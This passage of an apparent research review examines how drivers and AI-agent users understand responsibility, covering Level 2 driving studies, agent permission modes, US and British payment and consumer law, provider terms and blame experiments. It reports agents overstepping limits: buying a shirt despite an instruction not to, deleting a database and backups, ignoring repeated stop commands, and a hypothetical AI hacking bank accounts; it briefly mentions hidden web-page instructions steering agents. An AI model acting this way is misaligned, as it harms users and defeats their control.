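An older survey suggests that this trust can extend to treating a partially automated car as self-driving. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, first released the survey in 2022, and *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) is the journal version. It covered about 200 regular users each of General Motors' Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Tesla's Autopilot. All three are Level 2 systems, yet 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their system as self-driving. All three groups also said they were more likely to do things unrelated to driving while the system was on.

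The difference between brands suggests that design affects what drivers think they may do, and Super Cruise does allow them to take their hands off the wheel. But Mueller and colleagues caution that the brands' owners also differ. Being "comfortable treating" a system as self-driving is also different from believing that the law allows it, since a person can be comfortable breaking a rule they know. The products have changed since then, but in the 2025 Ipsos survey, people who had used assistance features were also more often wrong about responsibility than people who had not.

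Users describe themselves more favourably when researchers ask them directly about modes. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2021) surveyed users of Level 2 cars, many recruited through Tesla clubs and charging stations. Respondents gave an average rating of 4.42 out of 5 when asked whether they always knew when the automated mode was on. This is weak evidence of mode awareness, because a driver who is confused about the mode doesn't know they are confused. A proper test has to compare what drivers believe with what the car is doing.

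### Attention and time

A driver who knows both the rule and the mode may still be unable to act. In a Level 2 car, the driver's main task is to watch for failures that rarely happen. If a feature needed the driver to intervene once every 5,000 miles, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would have to intervene about twice a year. If the manufacturer made the feature ten times as reliable, that would fall to once in five years, but the driver would have the same duty to watch.

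People are poor at supervising automated systems. Nordhoff and colleagues summarise research in which people struggled to monitor a system for long periods, trusted it too much once it had proved reliable, and turned to other activities even when researchers had told them to keep watching. When a machine takes over the routine work, people must still deal with its failures, but they lose the experience that would have prepared them to do so. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, trace this point to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation".

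In extreme cases, the driver hardly takes part in the driving. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 incidents involving AI systems, describes a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot routinely for months. During 37 minutes of the trip on which he died, his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds.

To take over, the driver has to see what is on the road, understand it and predict what will happen next before choosing what to do. The ten-second minimum in the United Nations regulation and the one-minute limit in the Volvo study leave time for this, but they apply only when the car gives a warning.

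Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied failures that come without an alarm. In a motion simulator, 48 drivers supervised a Level 2 car on a city route where the system failed six times, for example by not detecting a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. The hazard, or a clue to it such as the parked vehicle, came into view at least eight seconds in advance, longer than the five-second minimum recommended in earlier research.

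In about 15% of these failures, the driver did not take over at all. Those who did took over, on average, about 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 15 metres in that time, roughly the distance it needs to brake to a stop on a dry road. The simulator recorded a success as soon as the driver turned the wheel by more than ten degrees or pressed the brake by more than a tenth of its travel, and then skipped the rest of the event, so some of the drivers counted as successful would probably have crashed on a real road. Drivers reacted about a second later when the hazard was initially hidden than when it was in plain view, and about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day.

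The drivers had several advantages. They were 28 years old on average, were already familiar with driver assistance and had practised on one silent failure before the test. Three-quarters of them had an experimental windscreen display showing what the system had detected, where it planned to go, or both. Six failures in one drive gave them good reason to stay alert, whereas real drivers may go months without seeing one. But nobody gets hurt in a simulator, so they may have taken the task less seriously than on the road.

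Drivers also reacted slowly in earlier experiments that the same researchers review. Drivers occupied with another task responded later to silent failures of lane-keeping and left their lane more often. In another experiment, drivers braked later after a silent failure than when they drove the car themselves.

### Duties that people cannot reliably perform

Fuller, like Porter and colleagues, holds that a duty must be possible to fulfil, which supports an argument against relying on the driver's duty to supervise. A rule guides people by giving them a reason to choose one action over another. If the system fails silently after the driver's attention has faded, the driver may have no time to choose. The duty then determines who pays for the crash, but it has not guided the driver, however well they understood it.

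This argument is convincing about the last second before a crash. But drivers make earlier choices, such as whether to switch the feature on, use it at night or pick up a phone, and none of these requires exceptional attention. A duty that a driver can't always fulfil may still influence these choices.

Suppose that a driver who watches the road misses 15% of silent failures, as in the simulator, and that one who uses a phone misses 60%. Suppose also that there is one failure in every 1,000 trips, and that each missed failure costs the driver £10,000. The expected cost of a trip is then £1.50 for the driver who watches and £6 for the one on the phone. Trying harder won't bring the £1.50 down to zero, but liability still gives the driver a reason to put the phone away, because doing so saves an expected £4.50 a trip. It also gives them a reason to leave the feature off when using it is worth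 less than £1.50 to them, if driving without it is no riskier.

This reply is weak because it assumes drivers know how often the system fails and how likely they are to miss a failure. A driver who has never seen a failure might put the chance at one in a million trips. Both expected costs are then below a penny, and liability has practically no effect on either choice. The regular users whom Mueller and colleagues surveyed were fully responsible for their cars, yet reported doing more things unrelated to driving when the system was on. Liability may have limited this increase, but it clearly did not prevent it.

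A duty can also be so demanding that careful people avoid driver assistance altogether, while overconfident people keep using it. Legislators who want people to use it safely would do better to require something users can do at each moment, such as keeping their eyes on the road, which a car can also monitor.

The law is sometimes less harsh than the argument assumes. Negligence requires only reasonable care, so a driver who was watching and had one second to react may not be liable, even if other people still blame them. Most drivers in the simulator responded in some way, so drivers can perform the duty, but not reliably. The British scheme does not impose this duty on users of self-driving features, since a user-in-charge is not responsible for a silent failure. The hardest duty to perform therefore falls on drivers using driver assistance, where the legal rule is simplest and the boundary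 doesn't move.

### Modes in AI agents

AI agents also have modes, though users may not think of them that way. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask before it acts, make edits without asking, only make plans, or bypass permission checks. *Permission modes*, a page of the product's documentation, explains that pressing Shift and Tab cycles through the main modes and that a status bar shows which one is on. Someone in "auto" mode who presses the keys once reaches manual mode. If they press twice by mistake, they reach the mode that accepts edits, which they can tell from the status bar.

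The mode a session starts in can also change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces a new default for several subscription plans, under which an automatic classifier screens the agent's actions. It also reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Bypassing the checks can make sense in a sealed test environment, but if a user keeps that setting when they move to real files, a mistake can do more damage even though the mode is the same.

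Background runs are harder to follow because the user may see nothing until the work is finished. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one of the 18 software practitioners interviewed said it was impossible to perceive what an agent's "sub-agents", the helpers it starts for parts of a task, were doing. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students were surprised when an agent wrote files or sent emails without warning, a reaction the study compares with pilots' surprise at cockpit automation. Watching the agent work can narrow the user's attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising a web agent avoided manipulative designs more often in most tasks, but they concentrated on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

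Attention fades in long sessions with agents much as it does in cars. In the survey that followed their interviews, Salerno and colleagues found that about a third of respondents had become less careful with permission requests over time. Dissanayake and colleagues tested supervision directly by having 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Some mistakes failed the supplied checks, while others, which the researchers call silent defects, passed them. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they still missed 43 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of these missed cases, they rated their confidence in the faulty solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

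A visible failure made the programmers more alert, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The programmers also had an advantage over drivers because they could take as long as they liked. Those who caught a defect averaged 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed one.

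Other agents leave users no such time. In one incident that Wang, Zhu and colleagues collected, a coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another, the user understood what was happening and repeatedly told the agent to stop, but it kept deleting emails.

No study appears to have directly measured whether users of AI agents know which mode is on, by asking them during a session and comparing their answers with the agent's log. The closest evidence comes from *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), in which 14 employees of a large technology company designed and ran agents on a coffee chain's website. Seven of them lost track of whether the agent was running, had stopped, had hit an error or was waiting for them, although they were watching closely. One did not notice that the agent had put four croissants in the basket. Some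 had chosen to hide the agent's actions, which made it harder to keep track. The researchers were studying how people design agents, so they did not test everyone's awareness in the same way.

Self-assessments are more favourable here too. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73% of practitioners said they fully understood their agents' behaviour. Incident reports can't settle the question either. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that they rarely describe approval requirements or background running consistently, so an investigator often can't tell which mode the agent was in, let alone which mode its user thought it was in.

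## AI agents: a boundary set by permissions, payment law and contract terms

Just as a driver under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act needs to know which feature is on, someone using an AI agent needs to know its mode. They also need to know what access they gave it, how they paid, which terms they accepted and whom to ask for a refund, because their responsibility depends on these too.

### A shirt the user did not want

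*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway. When the user disputes the charge, the shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has one of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has one of the charge. All three records can be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task.

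Luitel explains how this can happen. The user may have connected the agent to an account weeks earlier, and the agent may still hold a valid access token, data that a website accepts as proof of permission. The instruction not to buy applies only to the current task and stays with the agent's provider. The shop receives the token but not the instruction, so it completes the sale.

The user has therefore set a broad limit on what the agent can do and a narrow one on what it should do this time. Whether the user has to pay depends largely on which limit counts in law.

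### Paying by debit card

In the United States, Regulation E determines when a bank must refund a debit card payment. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, official guidance from the consumer finance regulator, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave that person the card or login details, the transfer does not count as unauthorised unless the consumer had already told the bank that the person could no longer make transfers.

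The user in Luitel's example gave the agent access to a card and told it not to buy, but didn't tell the bank. The bank therefore probably owes no refund. The US law firm Goodwin reaches the same conclusion in *Authorizing Agentic Payments*. When a consumer hands over credentials so that an agent can pay, it writes, the law presumes the transfer authorised, even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. Goodwin calls this question "largely settled" between a user and their bank.

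A lot of money can depend on whether a transfer counts as unauthorised. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, sets out the limits on what a consumer owes for unauthorised transfers. A consumer whose card is stolen owes at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and at most $500 if they tell it later but within 60 days of the bank sending the relevant statement. After those 60 days, there is no limit on their liability for further transfers that an earlier report would have prevented. A consumer who still has their card owes nothing if they report an unauthorised transfer within the 60 days. The user in the example still has the card, so they would owe nothing if the transfer counts as unauthorised and they report it in time. If it counts as authorised, they would owe the full $30,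 or the full $3,000 if the agent had spent that much.

The bank's duty doesn't depend on how careful the user was. The CFPB explains that a bank can't make consumers pay more because they were negligent, even if they wrote the PIN on the card. But careful instructions don't entitle the user to a refund either, so a user who typed "do not buy it" is in the same position as one who told the agent to buy whatever it liked. A spending limit given only to the agent would not help the user in a claim against the bank, though it might help in one against the agent's provider.

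This rule is fairly clear because it has few conditions and users can observe the facts that usually matter, namely whether they handed over the card details and whether they told the bank to stop accepting payments from the agent. But, like the at-will rule on dismissal, it probably conflicts with what most people expect. Someone who has expressly refused to buy a shirt is unlikely to guess that they have authorised the payment for it.

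Fraud changes the result. The CFPB treats a transfer as unauthorised if a criminal buys a shirt with card details stolen from a company's computers or obtained by tricking the user. It does not cover the case in which hidden instructions on a web page cause an agent to buy something. There, the instructions manipulate the agent without anyone stealing the card details or tricking the user. All three purchases could look the same on a bank statement.

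### Paying by credit card

Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which uses a different test. Goodwin explains that a credit card payment is authorised if the person who initiated it had actual, implied or apparent authority. The instruction not to buy rules out actual authority. Apparent authority depends on what the user's conduct reasonably leads others to believe. A user who connects a card to an agent that can check out arguably gives shops good reason to believe the agent is allowed to buy, so the payment could count as authorised despite the instruction.

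Credit card users, however, have another option under the Truth in Lending Act, which Regulation Z implements. They can dispute a charge for goods they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. A user who refuses the parcel, or sends it back unopened, could argue that they never accepted the shirt. Goodwin, which advises payment companies, says the card issuer must investigate and credit the consumer's account, and that in practice the shop bears the loss. It warns shops that customers who simply dislike what an agent chose have a reason to present their complaint as one of these disputes.

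Two people could therefore give the same instruction and receive the same shirt but have different rights, because one had stored a debit card and the other a credit card.

### Whether software is a "person"

Both tests refer to a person who initiates the payment, and it is unsettled whether software can be that person. The CFPB's answers on unauthorised transfers date from 2021 and don't mention AI agents. Goodwin draws no distinction between a human and an AI that receives a user's credentials, but acknowledges that current law doesn't specifically address payments by AI agents.

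For debit cards, the user probably loses whichever answer a court gives:

- If the agent is only a tool, like a web browser, the user made the payment, so nobody else did.
- If the company that runs the agent made the payment, that company is a legal person, and the user gave it the card details.
- If the software made the payment by itself and is not a person, then no "person other than the consumer" initiated it, and it falls outside the definition of an unauthorised transfer.

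To win, the user would have to show both that the company made the payment and that the user had given the card details only to the software. The second point might be arguable when the agent runs on the user's own computer and the company never receives the details, but then it is harder to show that the company made the payment.

The question could matter more for credit cards, because the test depends on authority. A user could argue that software cannot hold authority, so nobody with authority initiated the payment. The card issuer could reply that the user or the company acted through the software. Lawyers have not settled this, so users can't be expected to know the answer. Most would not need to, since their right to dispute goods they did not accept doesn't depend on the answer.

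### The claim against the agent's provider

A user whose bank owes nothing may still have a claim against the company that provides the agent. Goodwin regards the provider's liability as the main open question in US law. The payment statutes do not resolve it, so courts have to apply general common-law principles case by case. The result depends on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

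The shirt is an easy case by that measure, because the user expressly ruled out the purchase. Goodwin's harder example is a flight booking that meets every criterion the user gave but leaves one hour between flights to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, and the provider could answer that the user never mentioned connection times. No user can list every condition in advance, so disputes like this will remain common even if agents follow instructions perfectly.

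Visa now requires companies that provide agent payments to register with it, verify the user's instruction and apply limits that match what the user delegated. Following these rules will probably protect a company from Visa's penalties, but not from its users' claims. But few people would go to court over a $30 shirt, so whether a user recovers the money for a small purchase is likely to depend on whether the provider chooses to pay.

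### Buying from a British shop

A British shopper has a simpler remedy for the shirt. The CMA's guidance for businesses cites 2013 regulations that let consumers cancel certain purchases if they change their mind, and a 2015 act that covers faulty goods. A shopper who cancels within the time limit can probably return the shirt for a refund without proving that the agent ignored an instruction, and the shop doesn't need to investigate who chose it.

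This remedy works only against the shop and only for purchases that consumers may cancel. It doesn't settle whether a bank must refund a payment or whether the agent's provider must compensate the user. Those questions matter when the agent has bought something the user can't return.

The CMA's guidance covers businesses that use agents to deal with customers, not consumers whose own agents buy the wrong thing. A CMA research paper published the same day, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), is more relevant to those consumers. It describes a hypothetical service whose agent shops, switches suppliers and cancels subscriptions for a customer. Its suggested safeguards include "liability if agent acts outside customer instructions". The CMA labels this list illustrative, so such liability is something a good service might offer, not something British law already guarantees. The paper does state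 that consumer law applies whether people or AI systems make the decisions, so a provider that misled customers about its agent's limitations could already be breaking the law.

On 30 October 2026, the four regulators in the DRCF published a joint statement on how existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to personal agents, according to an update to the web page for the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers*. The statement also covers how the regulators will work with one another and with the government as use of these agents grows.

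The table compares the likely results for the shirt.

| Purchase | What the result mainly depends on | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card | Whether the user gave the agent the card details | The bank owes no refund |
| US credit card | Apparent authority, and whether the user accepted the goods | The payment may count as authorised, but the user can dispute it, and the shop usually bears the loss |
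| British online shop | Whether the user cancels in time | The user returns the shirt and the shop refunds it |

The instruction not to buy matters most in a claim against the provider, where the law is least certain, but it is not decisive in any of these cases.

### Businesses that use agents

The rule for businesses is easier to learn. The CMA tells British businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. If a shop gives customers longer to return goods than the law requires, and its AI agent refuses a refund to a customer who is still within the shop's deadline, the shop is responsible. A business that breaches consumer protection law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may also have to compensate customers.

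Managers already know that a firm answers for its staff, so comparing AI agents to staff gives them a familiar norm that happens to match the law. The boundary is also fixed, so it is about as easy to recognize as a boundary can be.

Private users have no such official comparison, but they could think of an agent as a person to whom they have lent their debit card. Those who do would correctly predict the result under Regulation E. The comparison is less reliable for credit cards, and the British right to cancel does not depend on who placed the order.

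The CMA's comparison covers a firm's duties to its customers, not the firm's own losses when its agent overspends. In the United States, businesses have less protection against such losses than consumers do. Goodwin explains that if a bank and a business customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. A freelancer who uses one agent to buy ink for both home and work could therefore have different rights over two identical orders.

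### What the contract terms put on users

Users also accept a contract with the agent's provider. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) studied the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and DeepSeek as they stood on 6 November 2025. Pairs of annotators answered 59 questions about each service from the viewpoint of an EU consumer.

All six sets of terms made users solely responsible for ensuring that outputs met the provider's rules, and liable for those outputs, particularly when third parties complained. No provider accepted liability for outputs, and none explained how users could control them well enough to meet this duty. Pandit and colleagues point out that an output depends partly on the provider's model and on instructions the provider adds to the user's own. The user can only change the request and try again.

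The terms may not be fully enforceable. Pandit and colleagues argue that they are potentially unfair under EU consumer law. In the US, the CFPB explains that no agreement can waive a consumer's rights under the act that Regulation E implements, so a provider could not use its terms to take away users' right to a refund after a real theft. But most users won't know this. If they react as employees do to unenforceable non-compete clauses, many who read the terms will believe that they are bound by all of them.

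These terms mostly concern text and images. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, some of which carry out long tasks by themselves. Under these documents, the user remains responsible no matter how much of the work the agent did alone. Treude concludes that they treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent. If a shopping agent's provider took the same approach, it would treat the shirt as the user's purchase even though the user had said not to buy it.

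Anthropic's consumer terms explicitly cover "Actions", including manipulating software, and put all use at the user's own risk. They limit Anthropic's total liability to $100 or the amount the user paid, whichever is greater. This would cover the price of a shirt but probably not the loss from a deleted database. Replit, which makes a programming platform, requires users to cover any loss it suffers because of how they use the platform.

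Treude also found that product interfaces rarely display these duties. Many users see the terms only once, when they create an account, and may give the agent much wider permissions months later.

### Terms that require checks and products that skip them

*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares providers' terms with the documentation for four coding agents, using 121 archived items. The two companies in the study make checking the user's duty, but offer products that can work without a human check.

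GitHub's terms require individual users to review, test and validate an AI feature's output before using it. Its documentation describes the prompt that asks for permission as a key safety mechanism for agents running on a user's computer. It also describes an "autopilot" mode, in which the user grants full permissions and the agent finishes the task without asking for approval. Users can still comply with the terms by reviewing the finished code before they use it, but that review comes too late if the agent has already run a command that deletes files.

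Cursor, another coding tool, makes users responsible for evaluating any suggestion they use. It also sells a product that can evaluate a proposed change and approve it if the risk is below a threshold the user has set. The product records this as an approval. Farrag and Saber explain that the two are consistent on an ordinary reading of the contract, because people can delegate a check and remain responsible for it. They object that the resulting record does not show whether a person ever looked at the change.

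Under Cursor's terms, a user who switches on automatic code execution accepts "all risks associated with the execution of automatically generated code". Users could easily misunderstand this arrangement. They may reasonably infer from a company's offer of a mode without human checks that the company considers the checks unnecessary, or that it accepts the risk of leaving them out.

This is the opposite of the British rule for self-driving cars. When a user switches on an agent's most independent mode, these contract terms leave the user responsible and may list further risks the user accepts. A person who has learned from cars that they aren't responsible when the system runs by itself will be wrong to assume the same about their coding agent.

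The duty to check can also depend on the type of customer. Farrag and Saber searched three documents covering GitHub's volume-licence customers and found no express duty to check output, although background law may still impose one.

The study examined documents, so it does not show what users believe or do. It does give some idea of how hard the documents are to read. Farrag and Saber originally reported that eight statements were missing from the documentation, but later readers found five of them. If researchers who are looking for a statement can overlook it, ordinary users have little chance of finding it.

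### What shoppers expect

Most shoppers think someone else should pay for an agent's mistakes. In an online survey, Riskified (2026) asked 2,000 people aged 18 to 64 who should be responsible for unauthorised or erroneous purchases by AI. Half were in the United States and half in the United Kingdom, and all had bought something online in the previous three months.

| Who should be responsible | Share of respondents |
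|---|---|
| The AI platform | 50.8% |
| The retailer or brand | 23.2% |
| The shopper | 18.7% |

Riskified has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells fraud prevention to online merchants and guarantees them against chargebacks, which are payments that a card issuer takes back from a merchant after a customer disputes them. Merchants are more likely to buy these services if they expect many disputes over AI purchases.

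Also, the question asked who *should* be responsible rather than who is, so the 50.8% who chose the platform were not necessarily mistaken about the law. A shopper could know that a US bank would refuse a refund and still think the AI platform ought to pay. The question also combined unauthorised purchases with erroneous ones, although payment law treats a thief's purchase very differently from an agent's mistake.

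Some of Riskified's other results are a reason for caution about its figures. In its survey for the last quarter of 2025, 70% of consumers were at least somewhat comfortable with an agent buying things for them. One quarter later, 55% said they were not comfortable. Differences in the questions or the samples are at least as likely to explain this as a real change in opinion.

Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* similarly reports that online adults in the United States, Britain and Canada expect the AI platform to be held responsible when an agent makes a mistake with a purchase. They are also not confident that anyone will protect them. Three-quarters were uncomfortable with an agent paying by itself, even within spending limits they had set. Forrester, a market research company, gives no sample size for the survey in its public summary.

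In the studies of dismissal and criminal law, people's views of what the law should be predicted what they thought it was. If the same is true of agents, many users will assume that the provider pays. A user with that belief, deciding how often to check an order as in the earlier example, would see little reason to check at all. But nobody has shown that agent users infer what the law is from what they think it should be. The respondents who feared having no protection may be careful even though they think the platform ought to pay.

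### What users think they have authorised

Payment law and contracts depend on what a user authorised, but users may think they authorised less than their instructions suggest. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science undergraduates at one US university used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks, including finding a payment deadline, comparing internship offers, and drafting and sending an email to a professor. After each task, the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

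Trust fell most in the email task, to an average of 3.10, and the students' wish for the agent to ask before acting was strongest there, at 4.65. Checking which version of an assignment to submit had higher stakes but did not produce the same reaction, perhaps because the students could verify the answer before anything happened. The researchers call the students' reaction "delegation regret", meaning dissatisfaction with an agent for doing more than the user would have authorised, not for making an error. It appeared when the agent acted without showing a preview, even when the students rated the result as successful.

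The email result is a problem for any rule based on authority, because the task was to draft *and send* the email. The students seem to have expected a chance to read it first, but someone judging the dispute later might find that they had authorised what the agent did.

The sample was small and came from one field of study, and the students used invented documents and a test email account. The five tasks also differed in several ways, so the study can't establish which feature of the email task caused the reaction. The study is better evidence that regret can occur without an error than of how often it does.

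For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find those describing an agent handling a task in a way the user did not expect. They identified 4,367 such posts, which described 6,623 separate failures.

In 13% of these failures, the agent violated an explicit instruction, as in the shirt purchase. In another 7.5%, it acted outside the scope of the task, and in 4.2% it did something consequential without asking. These figures come from what people chose to post, mostly about coding, so they don't show how often agents fail.

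Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of failures. Participants tended to expect more severe failures to be harder to notice. The correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61 across the 23 types (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The study did not test whether people actually noticed failures, but the ratings suggest a practical problem, since users can't report an unauthorised payment or withdraw a permission until they know something has gone wrong. A purchase will appear on a bank statement, but many of an agent's other actions produce no similar notice.

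When participants described what they would change after a failure, the most common type of change, at 36%, was to give the agent different instructions. This may well make another failure less likely, but the user in the shirt example had already given a clear instruction, and under the US debit rules a clearer one would not have changed the bank's duty to refund. Removing the agent's access to the card, or telling the bank to stop accepting its payments, would do more to limit what the user might have to pay. Participants proposed changing permissions mainly after an agent had exceeded its authority. Most participants worked in software engineering or research, so other users may be less likely to think of changing permissions.

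### The missing test of legal knowledge

None of these studies asked agent users who is legally responsible and then compared their answers with the law. Riskified asked who should pay, the study of students measured trust and regret, and Mittal and colleagues asked about severity and noticeability. Treude's list of subjects for future research includes how developers read and understand contract terms.

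Kim's survey of dismissed workers is a model for such a test. Researchers could describe the shirt purchase to people who use agents and ask whether the bank or card issuer would have to refund it. Some would read that the user had paid by debit card, and others by credit card. If both groups gave the same answers, they would probably be relying on a general sense of fairness. They could also be asked about a purchase by a thief who had stolen the card details, so that someone who always answered "the user pays" would not score well.

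Researchers would have to ask who should pay separately from who legally has to, so that they don't mistake an opinion about fairness for a belief about the law. They would also have to leave out some of the most interesting cases, such as a purchase caused by hidden instructions on a web page, because those cases have no settled answer yet to mark people's responses against.

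## How people divide blame between a person and a machine

Users who don't know the legal rule may judge who is responsible by who seems to deserve the blame. People surveyed about dismissal and criminal law similarly tended to assume that the law matched their own sense of fairness. Experiments on blame therefore show what such users would probably conclude.

Blame also influences legal outcomes, particularly in the United States, where juries decide many injury claims. Avery, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, points out that jurors' likely beliefs affect what insurers and defence lawyers offer to settle before trial. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, note that decisions about legal causation often rest on common sense. A driver's guess about whom a stranger would blame is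 therefore also a rough guess about whom a jury would blame.

### The moral crumple zone

When a complex automated system fails, people may hold the nearest human responsible even if that person had little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this effect after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, although a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the operator's expense.

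One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in one crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed the accident on human error, and one report mentioned only at the end that the control room's design made it hard to tell what was happening. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to judging their actions apart from the design and management that shaped them.

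Elish also discusses the crash of Air France Flight 447 and the Uber crash in Arizona. Avery calls this evidence anecdotal. A company has an obvious motive to blame an operator, but that doesn't explain why a juror with nothing at stake would do the same.

### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) tested how people divide blame between two drivers who share control of a car. In each story, one driver was in charge, the other supervised, and the car killed a pedestrian. In some stories, the car was on a safe course until the supervisor wrongly swerved. In others, it was heading for the pedestrian, and neither driver changed course.

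The table gives average ratings from the second study, calculated from its published regressions, which each covered 382 participants. The ratings combine blame with causal responsibility, and the machine's ratings combine the car with the company that made it.

| Who drives and who supervises | What goes wrong | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine drives, human supervises | Human wrongly swerves | 83 | 22 |
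| Human drives, machine supervises | Machine wrongly swerves | 24 | 78 |
| Machine drives, human supervises | Both fail to avoid the pedestrian | 70 | 60 |
| Human drives, machine supervises | Both fail to avoid the pedestrian | 73 | 49 |

When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about as much whether it was a human or a machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more. A machine that failed in the same way in a fully autonomous car received a rating of 76, so sharing control with a human who also failed lowered the machine's rating by 16 to 27 points.

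Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain why they blamed the human more. This difference disappeared in a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) also cite an experiment by Franklin and colleagues in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested.

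The story in which the machine drives and both it and the person fail most closely resembles a crash with driver assistance on. Drivers who shared these intuitions would expect to receive a large part of the blame. They might also expect the manufacturer to receive nearly as much, and wrongly conclude that this reduces their own duty to watch the road.

### Drivers who had little chance to react

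Awad and colleagues' stories did not say whether the human could have reacted in time. Another online experiment varied this by giving each of 250 people one of five accounts of a crash. In each account, a car drove itself without trouble for a long time, then suddenly prompted the driver to take over in an emergency, and the driver failed to do so. The driver had either been attentive or been distracted, for seconds or minutes, by something like the entertainment system or by their own wandering thoughts.

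Participants recognised that distraction made it harder to take over. On a 100-point scale, they rated distracted drivers about 31 points less aware than attentive ones, and they rated less aware drivers as less able to act. But this reduced ability had no measurable effect on how much they blamed the driver. They held distracted drivers about ten points more responsible than attentive ones, whether the driver had been using a screen or had drifted off. They held the car and its manufacturer far less responsible than the driver, and did not assign them more responsibility when the driver was less able to act.

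Many participants argued that the driver had chosen to use the system and so had accepted a duty to supervise it. This argument is reasonable if the driver turned to the entertainment system, but weaker if the driver's mind wandered, since attention tends to fade during long supervision. The researchers had not told participants about this problem, and more than half of the participants never drove partially automated cars.

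Avery studied crashes that happened after an AI had handed control back to a human. Thirty jury-eligible Americans each read sixteen accident reports and rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI). The average rating was 12.5, and no report averaged 28 or more.

Some of these judgements were reasonable, because in certain reports the driver had been back in control for half an hour or more, which makes it hard to blame the handover. But participants also blamed the driver when the crash came within moments or minutes. When Avery replaced the AI on the scale with its developers or the company that created it, the averages were 12.5 for the developers and 15.4 for the company, so participants weren't shifting blame from the AI to the people behind it.

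Avery then asked 35 other people about seven concepts, including fault, blame, proximate cause and legal liability. Their answers hardly differed between concepts. A sample this small could miss modest differences, but the result supports the idea that people who don't know the law use blame as a substitute for it.

To find out whether people blame anyone who takes over a task from someone else, Avery used a story about bail. In the story, an expert recommended $40,000 for a defendant when $5,000 would have been more usual, the judge set bail at that amount, and researchers later suspected racial bias. Participants blamed the judge more when the expert was an AI than when it was a human, with average scores of 37.6 and 46.8 on a scale where 0 meant that the judge was definitely at fault. Both versions said that the judge was ultimately responsible, so that statement can't account for the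 difference.

Avery suggests that people assign less fault to machines because they don't regard them as moral actors. Participants rated the judge's moral capacity at 63 out of 100, the human expert's at 50 and the AI's at 18. Higher ratings were correlated with more assigned fault, but that doesn't show that one caused the other.

Explaining the problem to participants reduced the effect. In another experiment with 80 people, half read that research shows handovers put the person taking over at a disadvantage. Their average was 49.4, close to equal fault, compared with 38.3 for the other half. But participants read a blunt statement that handovers set people up to fail, which the manufacturer's lawyers would presumably contest in a real trial.

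### When an AI chooses the harmful means

People sometimes blame the machine more than the person. In the first experiment by Carro and Lagnado, 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to generate money. The user did not suggest anything illegal, but the AI hacked into bank accounts. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and the user's at 45, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

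Later experiments changed what the human and the AI did. The table gives average blame ratings.

| What happened | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| User orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 87 | 47 |
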